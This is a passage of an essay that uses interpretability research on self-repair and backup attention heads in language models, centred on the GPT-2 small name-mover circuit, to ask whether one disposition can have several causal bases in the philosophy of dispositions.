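# Backup circuits in language models and whether one disposition can have several causal bases

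## Dispositions, causal bases and switching off parts of a model

A language model is a neural network that reads text and scores every word that might come next. Researchers in interpretability, which studies how such networks produce their outputs, often switch off one part of a trained model and measure how its answers change. Losing an important part quite often does much less damage than expected, because later parts of the network change what they contribute and compensate for some of the loss. This makes it hard to say which part was originally responsible for the model's behaviour, a difficulty related to an older one in philosophy. Philosophers call a thing's tendency to behave in a certain way a disposition, and many of them hold that every disposition has a causal basis, which is some feature of the thing that causes the behaviour. A model that loses such a feature and still behaves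 much as before is a strange case for this view.

### Dispositions and their bases

Fragility is the usual example of a disposition. A fragile glass shatters when struck. The blow is the stimulus, the shattering is the manifestation, and the disposition is the glass's property of being such that it would shatter in those circumstances. The glass has this property even if nothing ever strikes it. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, counts background conditions such as temperature and gravity among the circumstances, as well as the blow.

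Language models have dispositions in the same sense. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts from a collection of factual statements, including one about Honus Wagner. A model that has learned that Wagner played baseball gives its highest score to "baseball" when the prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The prompt is the stimulus and the high score is the manifestation. The model has the disposition even when nobody is running it.

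Many philosophers have given up the view that having a disposition simply means that the manifestation would follow if the stimulus occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) reviews the counterexamples that led them to do so. For example, if you wrap a fragile glass in packing material and then strike it, it stays whole, yet it seems as fragile as before because the packing hasn't changed the glass. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition, meaning that it prevents the manifestation without removing the disposition.

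What makes the glass fragile is, on McKitrick's account, the way its silicon bonds. Enough strain breaks a few of the bonds, their breaking starts a chain reaction, and the glass shatters. This type of bonding is the causal basis of the glass's fragility, the property that causes the manifestation together with the stimulus. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argued that every disposition must have a causal basis, including dispositions that are irreducibly a matter of chance. That claim is the causal basis thesis. (They also argued that a disposition is distinct from its basis and that it causes nothing itself, but one can accept the causal basis thesis and reject both of those.)

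Later disputes depend on the wording of their definition of a causal basis. They defined it as the "property or property-complex" of the object that, together with the stimulus, is "the causally operative sufficient condition for the manifestation". For probabilistic dispositions, they required only that the basis be causally sufficient for the relevant chance. "Sufficient" means that the manifestation follows, given the stimulus and the basis. "Causally operative" adds that the basis must actually play a part in bringing about the manifestation, so a property that merely could have done so seems not to qualify. "Property-complex" allows a basis to have many parts.

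Sources differ on whether the definition says "the" or "a". The older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* quotes it as "the causally operative sufficient condition", and McKitrick's paraphrase also has "the". The 2018 revision has "a causally operative sufficient condition" instead. Only "the" suggests that there is exactly one such condition. The three philosophers probably wrote "the", since the older quotation and the paraphrase agree. But this is weak evidence that they meant to rule out a second basis, because people speak of "the cause" of a fire without denying that it had others.

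The thesis that every disposition has a causal basis allows a disposition to have several, just as "every town has a school" is true of a town with four schools. McKitrick says outright that several of an object's properties might each be efficacious for the same manifestation, and that we need not assume each disposition has only one basis. David Lewis's 1997 account, the best-known successor to the simple account of dispositions, also allows more than one. For Lewis, an object has a disposition if it has at least one intrinsic property that, if the object kept it for long enough, would join with the stimulus in causing the manifestation.

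It is uncontroversial that different objects can share a disposition but differ in its causal basis. Wine glasses and eggshells, for example, are both fragile but have little else in common. The harder case is one object that has two candidates for the basis of the same disposition at the same time.

Prior and her co-authors argued for the thesis from determinism. Suppose that the laws of nature and the state of the world together settle what happens next, and that someone knocks a supposedly fragile glass. Then it is already settled whether the glass breaks. If it does not break, they said, it was never fragile. If it does, some earlier condition was causally sufficient for the breaking and operative in producing it, and that condition is the basis of the glass's fragility. They then extended the argument to worlds where chance plays a part.

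Both steps have drawn objections. A glass in packing material may be fragile even though it is certain to survive the blow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if the glass does break, the sufficient condition need not be a property of the glass. It could be a property of some other object, or a long chain of earlier events. McKitrick adds that determinism, taken as the view that like situations lead to like results, does not guarantee that every event has a cause. Masks are also a problem for the definition. The wrapped glass has the right molecular structure and receives the blow but does not break, so the structure was not sufficient. The older encyclopedia text therefore drops the requirement of sufficiency and defines a basis as a property that, together with the circumstances, causally explains the manifestation whenever it occurs.

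These objections have much less force against a language model than against a glass. A model's weights are numbers fixed by training, and the weights and the prompt together determine every score by arithmetic. (Chance enters only afterwards, if a program picks the next word at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, which is a good reason to treat the score as the manifestation.) McGrath and colleagues note that researchers know a network's causal structure with complete certainty, down to the individual parameter, which is hardly ever true of the systems other scientists study. Apart from the prompt, everything that determines the score is inside the model, so the disposition has a causal basis somewhere in it.

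Naming the whole network explains nothing about Honus Wagner in particular, because the whole network is sufficient for everything the model does, including the score of "baseball". A useful answer would pick out a smaller part of the network.

### How a transformer arrives at a score

Most language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of similar layers. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer usually has many attention heads, which move information from one token's position in the text to another's. It also has an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of simple units called neurons, which transforms the information at each position separately.

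Most later work uses the description of this process given by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At each position the model keeps a running sum, called the residual stream. It starts as the list of numbers for the token itself, and every head and every MLP adds its output to it. The heads in a layer work in parallel and independently, so each head's output is a separate term in the sum. The stream itself does no processing, but later parts of the model can read from it whatever earlier parts have added, unless something in between has cancelled it. A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream in this way, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

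After the last layer the model rescales the sum and multiplies it by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per token, and a standard function turns them into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. Write C₁, C₂ and so on for the outputs of the components at the last position, and w for the row that belongs to the right answer. Then, apart from a constant,

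logit of the right answer = w·C₁ + w·C₂ + … + w·Cₙ

Each term in this sum is the amount that one component's own output adds to the answer's score. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this the component's direct effect. When a prompt has an obvious wrong answer, researchers often track the logit margin instead, which is the right answer's score minus that wrong answer's score. The margin splits into contributions from each component in the same way.

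Before the last multiplication, the model divides the residual stream by a number that reflects the stream's size (an operation called LayerNorm, or RMSNorm in a simpler variant). Changing one component's output also changes this divisor, which rescales every other term in the equation. The split into separate contributions is exact only while the divisor stays the same, so Rushing and Nanda compute direct effects with the divisor from the intact run.

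A component can be important even if its direct effect is small. Some heads produce information that later heads depend on, and they may add almost nothing to the answer's score directly.

### Ablation and self-repair

Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output while the model runs and seeing what changes. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over a batch of texts (mean ablation), or its output on a different text (resample ablation). Resample ablation has the advantage of using an output the component actually produces. A single replacement gives noisy results, so McGrath and colleagues took replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

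None of these methods removes a component without side effects. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablation may put the model into an internal state that no input could have produced and that it was never trained to handle. Zero ablation tends to disturb the size of the residual stream most. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, they looked at the 2% of tokens on which the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on about 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, about 99% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. A smaller divisor increases the effect of the remaining contributions. With another head from the model's last layer, where only the divisor could change in response, zero ablation sometimes raised the score of the right answer even though the head had been contributing to it.

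Ablation measures a component's total effect, which is the change in the answer's score when later components are free to respond to the loss. McGrath and colleagues define it in the notation of causal inference, where do(Z = z′) means that the experimenter sets Z to the value z′ whatever it would otherwise have been. If Y is the answer's score and z is the component's normal output, then

total effect = Y given do(Z = z′) − Y given do(Z = z)

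For the direct effect the experimenter makes the same replacement but resets every other component to the value it had in the intact run, so that the change can reach the score only by the direct path. (McGrath and colleagues state the direct effect as a change under replacement, and Rushing and Nanda as a contribution. A head that contributes 0.5 produces a change of about −0.5 when it goes.)

In a model of 7 billion parameters, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer was adding and may also remove something that later layers use. The total effect was smaller partly because later attention layers increased their contribution, a response they named the Hydra effect.

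Rushing and Nanda turn the discrepancy into a measure, for which they ablate one head at a time:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit of the right token. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which contributes close to zero to this token, so the direct effect changes by about −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that other changes in the model have made up for three fifths of what the head was adding. If the logit had fallen by 0.7, the formula would have given −0.2, which Rushing and Nanda would call breakage, meaning that later components did worse without the head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) uses the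 same accounting, with repair measured as the gap between the measured output and a baseline in which nothing responds.

The 0.3 is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, plus any effect of the divisor, so very different events inside the model can produce the same figure. In a toy example from McGrath and colleagues, one part of a system contributes nothing while another part is working normally, and supplies the whole missing amount once that other part fails. This is what the word "repair" brings to mind, and the backup heads that *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines in the small model GPT-2 look at least roughly like it.

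Rushing and Nanda describe a different kind of case, in which an early component adds x to the answer's logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, leaving a combined contribution of 0.3x. This partial cancelling is called erasure. If we zero-ablate the early component and the later one, with nothing to respond to, also drops to zero, the logit falls by 0.3x. The ablated component's direct effect falls by x, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x. But the later component has only stopped subtracting from the logit, and no component has taken over the early one's work. "Self-repair" is the name of a measured quantity, and a high value does not establish that the model contained a spare component.

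Suppose the repair is complete, so that ablating a head that adds 0.5 to the right answer's score leaves the score unchanged. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a component is "irrelevant or important yet compensated for". McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that has the effect in the intact model or the circuits that compensate when that layer is ablated, and they leave the question open.

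The 1982 definition does not immediately settle what the basis of a behaviour was when the behaviour survives the loss of what produced it. A condition can be sufficient without being necessary, so the head, along with whatever it relied on, may have been sufficient even though the score survives the ablation. The ablation does show that the rest of the model is sufficient without the head. There are therefore two candidates for a sufficient condition, and only one of them was clearly operative in the intact model.

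## Name-mover heads and their backups in GPT-2 small

The first known case of self-repair, and still the best documented, is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model scores "Mary" above "John". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced which heads produce this result. They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The disposition here is to score the indirect object above the subject on such prompts. Its manifestation is a positive logit margin, which in this example is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".

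Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Across 100,000 prompts, the right name outscored the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average margin was 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because many words other than a name can follow "gave a drink to".

### How the model arrives at "Mary"

A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The heads that Wang and colleagues found do roughly this.

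At each position in the text, an attention head forms a query from the residual stream there and compares it with a key from each position so far. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that key's position. The head then adds a transformed copy of the information there to the residual stream at the query's position. Where a head attends is therefore separate from what it writes, and another component can change where it attends by changing the query. Researchers number heads by layer and place within the layer, starting from zero, so head 9.6 is in layer 9 and the last layer of GPT-2 small is layer 11.

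The process starts at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads get the same result indirectly. Earlier previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went", and the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". Either way, the stream at the second "John" now encodes that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.

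Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) then move this information to the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. About half their attention goes to the second "John". Their output changes the queries of later heads, which then attend less to "John". The signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by substituting outputs from prompts with different names or a different word order, and found that position had more than twice the effect on the margin.

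Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, perform most of the remaining computation. At the last word, an average of 59% of their attention goes to the right name, which they copy to the output. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed each head's output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower that name's score.

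The circuit has 26 heads, including the backups described next. When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit and left the MLP layers alone, the margin kept 87% of its size, although the circuit failed their hardest test of completeness. They also predicted that if the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating the right name as well should cause mistakes. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the prompts, the margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the margin was 3.64.

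### How Wang and colleagues found the backups

Wang and colleagues identified the name movers using path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. They made this substitution only along the direct path to the logits and held all other heads fixed. This roughly measures the head's direct effect, although MLP layers along the path can still respond to the change.

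Each ablation replaced a head's output with its average over prompts with three different names. Averaging over the ordinary prompts would have removed information about which name was repeated, but the model could still have used the fact that one was. The three-name average removes both pieces of information while preserving the grammar of the sentence.

Every type of head in the circuit seemed to have several copies, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, and to their surprise the margin fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching in the ablated model. Heads that had previously made a slight positive contribution were now the main contributors, and the researchers named eight of them "backup name movers".

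The count of eight depends on the selection criteria. Wang and colleagues kept the heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class, a choice they describe as arbitrary. After the ablation, some S-inhibition heads also directly raised the margin, but the researchers left these in their own class. The eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 favours the first mention of the wrong name and 9.7 attends to the second mention.

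"Backup" is a poor description of two of these heads, 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and in an earlier layer than 10.0. Heads in a layer work in parallel, so ablating the name movers cannot change what these two heads write. Their output may still matter more after the ablation, for instance because the final rescaling of the residual stream is different. The other six heads are late enough to respond to at least two of the three name movers.

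Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the margin by less than before, and the other, 10.7, began to raise it. The small loss of 5% therefore reflects at least two changes: some heads copied more, and others suppressed less.

Wang and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network to keep it from depending too heavily on any of them.

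### Why the backups do less in the intact model

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain why a head that can copy "Mary" mostly does not. They found the explanation by studying how later heads respond to the name movers, beginning with the negative heads.

McDougall and colleagues mainly studied head 10.7, which does the same job on ordinary text as on prompts about Mary and John. If the text so far is "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model may predict "love" again just because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to "love" and lowering its score, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers call this copy suppression. When they ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, the remaining behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions across a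 large sample of web text.

On the prompt about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream. The negative heads attend to "Mary" and lower its score, as they do with any copied word, but not by enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, the negative heads have much less of a prediction to suppress. To test this, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads received from the name movers with the corresponding signal from a three-name prompt. The extra attention the negative heads paid to the right name over the wrong one fell almost to zero (0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10). This part of the repair is erasure in Rushing and Nanda's sense.

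The backups, by contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers copy it. Since backups raise the score of whatever they attend to, they then add less to that name's score. Ablating the name movers removes the signal that was drawing the backups' attention away, so they attend more to "Mary" and copy her name more strongly. After the ablation, the negative heads subtract less from the margin and the backups add more, so both changes raise it.

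McDougall and colleagues found evidence for this in the model's weights, without running the model on any prompt. For 141 names, they combined the matrix that determines what a name mover writes with the matrix that determines where a later head attends. For each pair of heads, they then ranked how strongly the later head would attend to the name that the name mover had copied. A typical rank near 1 means the later head attends most to the copied name, and a rank near 141 means it avoids that name. The negative heads attended more to copied names, and the backups avoided them.

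A backup head's attention depends on what the name movers have written to the residual stream, and ablating them is only one way to change that. The same weights make the backup contribute less when the name movers are intact and more when they are ablated, and no part of the mechanism detects a failure.

What the backups respond to is less clear. The prediction of "Mary" corresponds to one direction in the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from the output of the name movers (and of head 10.7) before it reached the later heads, and this made little difference for most backups. Strengthening the direction did not reliably turn the backups' attention away from "Mary" either. Some other part of the name movers' output must control the backups, but McDougall and colleagues could not say what it represents. Even the negative heads responded only partly to the predicted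 name.

They also worked out how much of the repair comes from copy suppression. For every later head they compared its direct contribution to the margin before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. The share of the repair due to one head c is then

share of head c = (y_c − x_c) / (sum of y − x over all later heads)

The two negative heads together account for 39%. The paper's text describes ablating all three name movers, but the caption of the figure with these results mentions only those in layer 9, so it is unclear which ablation produced the 39%. The remaining 61% is the net change in all other later heads, so we cannot credit all of it to the eight backups.

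These results also weaken the dropout hypothesis, at least for copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Whether dropout has anything to do with the backups is still an open question.

### How much the backups contribute

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, measures what the same three name movers and eight backups contribute as groups. Its margins are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues because it uses a single sentence template, four samples of 96 prompts, and zero ablation instead of an average over three-name prompts. Ablating the name movers lowered the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%.

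The table shows the direct contributions to those two margins. The row for MLP layers and embeddings is the margin minus the heads' contributions. The first column is off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Part of the model | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
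| MLP layers and embeddings | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Logit margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

If nothing else had changed, the margin would have dropped almost to zero. Applying Rushing and Nanda's formula to the margin gives a self-repair of 2.24, or 89% of what the name movers had been adding.

The backups supplied only about half of this. The other 133 heads supplied slightly more, as their net contribution changed from opposing the right name to favouring it. These heads include the two negative name movers, which the earlier results suggest account for much of the shift, though the paper gives no separate figure for them. Each column also uses the final divisor from its own run, so part of every change may be rescaling. Saying that three heads fail and eight others take over therefore leaves out about half of what happened.

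The backups were also active in the intact model, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls them dormant. They added 0.57 to the margin, more than a fifth of what the name movers added. Ablating the eight backups while the name movers were still working lowered the margin by 0.30, about as much as ablating the three name movers alone (0.28). The backups also attended far more to the right name than other heads did, 0.19 on average against 0.03. Head 10.6 is a typical example on a small scale. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 in the intact model to 0.21 once the name movers were ablated.

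The backup heads contribute gradually more as the name movers weaken, rather than switching on at a threshold. The researchers reduced the name movers' output a quarter at a time and, at each step, also ablated a backup to measure how much of the margin depended on it. The extra loss from ablating an average backup rose in almost equal steps, from 0.047 with the name movers at full strength to 0.104 with them gone. It did not rise for randomly chosen heads.

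When the eleven heads in both groups were ablated one at a time, the losses added up to 0.67. Ablating all eleven together produced a loss of 1.30, 1.9 times as much. For a random set of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum of the individual losses. The difference arises because the remaining heads in the group can compensate when any one is ablated, so single ablations understate how important the heads are as a group.

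Even so, 1.30 is only half the intact margin. With all eleven heads removed, the average margin was still about 1.27 and the model's accuracy on the task was 71%. Other parts of the model can therefore support the behaviour without any of the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled name movers or backups.

These joint ablations show that the backups matter once the name movers are gone, but not that the *change* in the backups matters, because ablating the backups also removes the 0.57 they were already contributing. To isolate the change, the researchers ablated the name movers and held each backup at its output from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, which matches the backups' direct contribution in the intact model only by coincidence. The backups' response therefore sustains part of the margin, but with that response blocked, the margin was still about 1.72,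 two thirds of its original size. Freezing heads 9.0 and 9.7 can have had no effect, since their outputs would not have changed anyway.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they knew the right answer to every prompt and could look for heads that raised its score. The method that gives *Conditional Co-Ablation* its name does not need the right answer, though it does need to be told which heads are the primary ones. It ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads already gone, and compares the results:

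score of a head = size of its effect with the primaries ablated − size of its effect in the intact model

The "effect" is the change in the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the variance of those changes, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over prompts. A change that raises every logit equally has a size of zero because it doesn't change the probabilities. A head gets a high score only if its importance grows, so heads that are important in both conditions or unimportant in both get low scores.

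The paper tested whether this score would rank the eight known backups above the other 133 candidates. It reports the result as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. The score reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's importance from the intact model. Measuring the effects only after the primary heads were removed, without subtracting the intact effects, gave 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from the subtraction.

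Because there are so few backups to find, a method can have a high ROC-AUC and still rank many wrong heads near the top. Only four of the eight backups were among the method's top eight heads, and six were in its top twenty.

The growth that the score detects is specific to losing the name movers, and other equally damaging ablations do not produce the same ranking. To test this, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that most resembled the name movers in how much they lowered the margin, how much they disturbed the output and how deep in the model they were. When they used the 16 best matches as the "primary" heads, the average ROC-AUC for the known backups was 0.40, a little worse than guessing. Rescaling does not explain the result either, because holding the model's normalisation fixed raised the ROC-AUC for the name movers to 0.983.

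The backups are easier to find in the intact model than the comparison with attribution methods suggests. Heads that tend to be active on the same prompts as the name movers are often backups, and ranking heads by this alone gave 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gave 0.96. The first ranking requires knowing the name movers, and the second requires knowing how the task works. The paper proves that methods that examine heads one by one in the intact model could miss a perfectly silent backup, but these eight are not perfectly silent.

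Another difficulty is that Wang and colleagues chose the eight by what happened after an ablation, which favours any method that does the same. The researchers therefore drew up a second list using only signs visible in the intact model. Three of its five heads are on the original list, and two, 11.1 and 11.6, are new. The score also did well on this list, at 0.983. But the differences between the lists and the results of the freezing test both give reason to doubt that the original eight are the complete set. Freezing the method's own top eight reduced the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by one of the attribution methods, none of them a documented backup, reduced it by 1.36. The researchers warn against reading these losses as shares of the total repair, but the losses show that heads outside the original list take part in it.

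Beyond this circuit the evidence is much weaker. The researchers ablated four types of head in GPT-2 small (name movers, S-inhibition heads, induction heads and duplicate-token heads), using three prompt templates for each. In each of the twelve cases they froze the remaining heads one at a time to measure how much repair each did, then compared the resulting ranking with the one from their score. The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. It was 0.204 for the name movers and 0.030 for the duplicate-token heads. The score separates the known backups well from other heads, but it gives only a slight indication of how much repair a given head does.

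The paper also tested the method on eight other models with up to 8 billion parameters, using induction heads as the primary set. In all eight, ablating the selected heads along with the primary ones did more damage than ablating random heads. But in three of the eight, ablating the model's next-strongest induction heads instead did even more damage, and the best attribution method slightly outperformed the paper's method on average across model families. This experiment measures how much a model depends on the selected heads once its main induction heads are ablated. It does not check the selected heads against known backups, because researchers have a documented list only for GPT-2 small's name-mover circuit.

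## Several bases, or one larger basis

GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" when its name movers are working, and by nearly as wide a margin after researchers ablate them. One can describe the disposition as having at least two causal bases, only one of which the ablation destroys, or as having a single basis that includes both the name movers and the heads that make up for their loss. Both descriptions fit all the measurements. They differ on which properties of the model count as causing the answer.

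### The case for several bases

Like Prior and colleagues, Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, required at least one basis per disposition and set no upper limit. With the references to time simplified, his analysis is:

x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if x underwent s and kept B for long enough, s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of r

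An intrinsic property is one an object has regardless of its surroundings. Lewis's example is Willie, a weak and peaceful man with a very big brother who is neither weak nor peaceful. Anyone who picks on Willie will get hurt, but the disposition responsible belongs to his brother, because the property that would cause the harm is the brother's.

A cause is x-complete if it includes every property of x that belongs to the full cause, even if it omits conditions outside x. Lewis added this requirement because of a case in which a glass has half of a basis for breaking and would gain the other half only when struck. The half it already has would be one cause of the breaking, yet the unstruck glass doesn't seem fragile.

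Under this requirement, the name movers in GPT-2 small are not a basis on their own, because they depend on the S-inhibition heads and the heads before those. The candidate bases are therefore whole routes through the model, one ending in the name movers and the other in the backups. The two routes presumably share most of their earlier parts.

Any property that passes Lewis's test is a basis, and two properties of one object can both pass. *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* restates the analysis with "some intrinsic property B" but then calls B "the relevant causal basis", which suggests that there is only one.

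Lewis discussed a glass that has two alternative bases for its fragility, one after the other. As soon as someone strikes the glass, it loses the first basis and gains the second, in time to break. He concluded that the breaking would not manifest the fragility the glass had before the blow, because by then the glass is fragile in a different way. GPT-2's backups differ because the weights that produce their response are present both before and after the ablation.

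On Lewis's analysis, an object can have several bases, but a backup is not automatically one of them. The test concerns what B would cause in the object as it is, with its other parts in place. A backup that stayed completely inactive while the primary components worked would cause nothing under those conditions, so it would fail the test.

### Two bases in one vial

Paterson (2018) argued in *Doxastic Dispositions* that one object can have several bases for the same disposition at once, and he returned to the argument in 2021. He was opposing the identity theory, the view that a disposition is identical to its causal basis.

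The identity theory assumes that properties are the same if they make the same causal contributions. A rubber band springs back because it is elastic, and also because it has polymer chains, so the theory treats being elastic and having polymer chains as one property. But a metal rod can be elastic too, because of its atomic lattice. If being elastic is identical both to having polymer chains and to having a lattice, then having polymer chains is identical to having a lattice, which is false. Philosophers call this problem multiple realisation. A common response is to identify only particular instances, so that this band's elasticity is its having polymer chains and that rod's elasticity is its having a lattice. This avoids the contradiction because the two instances of elasticity are different.

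Paterson's answer is to put both bases into one object. A vial holds two chemicals, either of which is enough to kill anyone who drinks it. The argument then goes through for a single instance:

1. This vial's poisonousness is identical to its containing the first chemical.
2. This vial's poisonousness is identical to its containing the second chemical.
3. So containing the first chemical is identical to containing the second.

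The conclusion is false, so at least one of the identities must be false, and there is no reason to reject one over the other.

Either chemical in the vial is enough for the disposition on its own, whereas a cigarette lighter needs its fuel, flint and sparker together. In 1973 J. L. Mackie gave a more ordinary example than the vial, a piece of cloth that absorbs water both into its fibres and into the gaps between them. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads and the name movers are like the parts of the lighter, while the name movers and their backups are more like the two chemicals.

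An identity theorist might reply that the vial has only one basis, which is that it contains both chemicals. Paterson answers by imagining two victims. Jones is completely resistant to the first chemical and dies of the second, while Smith is resistant to the second and dies of the first. If the vial's poisonousness were identical to its containing both chemicals, the combination would have caused both deaths. But a combination causes something only if each of its members contributes, and the first chemical contributed nothing to Jones's death.

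Saying that the vial has two instances of poisonousness, one per chemical, doesn't help, because two instances of the same property cannot be identical to two chemicals of different kinds. A remaining option is that the vial has two different dispositions, but Paterson holds that the manifestation alone determines which disposition a thing has. For example, he says that a vial of several *E. coli* strains that produce the same toxin and cause the same harm has one deadly disposition, even though different conditions would disable different strains.

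Paterson concedes that someone who distinguishes dispositions by their stimuli as well can still resist. He replies that such fine distinctions would already have separated the band's elasticity from the rod's, so no one would have needed to retreat to instances.

He concludes that a disposition is not identical to its basis even in a single instance. This counts against the identity theory but not against the causal basis thesis, because the philosophers who proposed that thesis also held that dispositions and bases are distinct. Paterson takes dispositions to be modal properties, which roughly means that they concern what could happen to an object. The bases make this possible, and there can be any number of them. *On the Nature of Dispositions* allows for several bases in another way, by treating a disposition as the property of having some appropriate causal base. An object with two bases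 has that property only once, just as a person with two sisters has the property of having a sister only once.

The vial is an imperfect match for the language model because Jones's resistance stops a chemical from working but leaves it in the vial, whereas ablation removes a head's output from the model. A closer parallel would be a type of prompt on which, in the intact model, the name movers do nothing and the backups produce the answer. Ablating heads on prompts where the name movers do work can't show whether the other type exists.

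### The case for one basis

Counting every sufficient part as a separate basis can produce too many bases. For example, a rope with ten strands might hold a certain load as long as any six are whole. There are 210 ways to choose six strands from ten, and each choice is enough to hold the load. It is more natural to say that the rope's strength has one causal basis, the ten strands together, which is more strands than the load requires, than to say that it has 210.

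The backup heads in GPT-2 small contribute more as the name movers weaken, just as a rope's remaining strands carry more of the load when others snap. In this respect the model is more like the rope than the vial, whose two chemicals work independently. It is therefore reasonable to treat the heads as parts of one mechanism. This fits the 1982 definition, since under it a basis can be a complex of properties.

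Let A be the property of having working name movers and B the property of having working backups, leaving aside the earlier heads that both need. The single basis could be either the disjunctive property A-or-B or the whole assembly of name movers with backups in reserve.

The disjunctive property has the advantage of matching the behaviour. If the model loses A but keeps B, it still has the disjunctive property and still gives the right name. It stops only when it has neither. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, lists several marks of causal relevance that philosophers have proposed, including counterfactual dependence, which means that an effect would not have occurred without its cause. Where A and B are each enough, the answer depends on the disjunction but not on either one alone.

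Exclusion is on the same list, and it is a problem for the disjunctive property. On the usual view, a property is not a cause if another property already fully causes the effect. When the name movers produce the answer, having A accounts for it, and also having A-or-B seems to add nothing. Some philosophers doubt that disjunctive properties exist at all.

Lewis illustrates why disjunctive properties attract suspicion with the property of either not being struck or breaking. If someone strikes a glass and it keeps this property, it must break, but only as a matter of logic, because the property doesn't cause the breaking. Lewis excludes it by requiring that a basis *cause* the response, and A-or-B must meet the same requirement. Paterson adds that anyone who accepts disjunctive bases could have used one for the rubber band and the metal rod, by saying that elasticity is having polymer chains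 or a lattice.

The assembly avoids these doubts because it is an actual arrangement of parts. In GPT-2 small it is also more than a list, since the weights make the backups' attention depend on what the name movers have written. This offers an answer to Paterson's objection about combinations, which assumes that each member must contribute every time. A part can belong to an assembly without always contributing, just as a spare tyre is part of a car's equipment even on journeys when it isn't used.

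The problem is that an assembly contains a part the behaviour doesn't need. If A is enough, then A and B together are also enough, but so are A, B and any head that has nothing to do with names. Sufficiency alone therefore can't keep irrelevant parts out of a basis. Excluding every part whose removal makes no difference would keep them out, but it would also exclude B.

### Minimal sufficient sets

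This rule leads to the idea of a minimal sufficient set, a set of components that is enough for the behaviour but no longer enough if any member is removed. McKitrick lists minimal sufficiency among the proposed marks of causal relevance.

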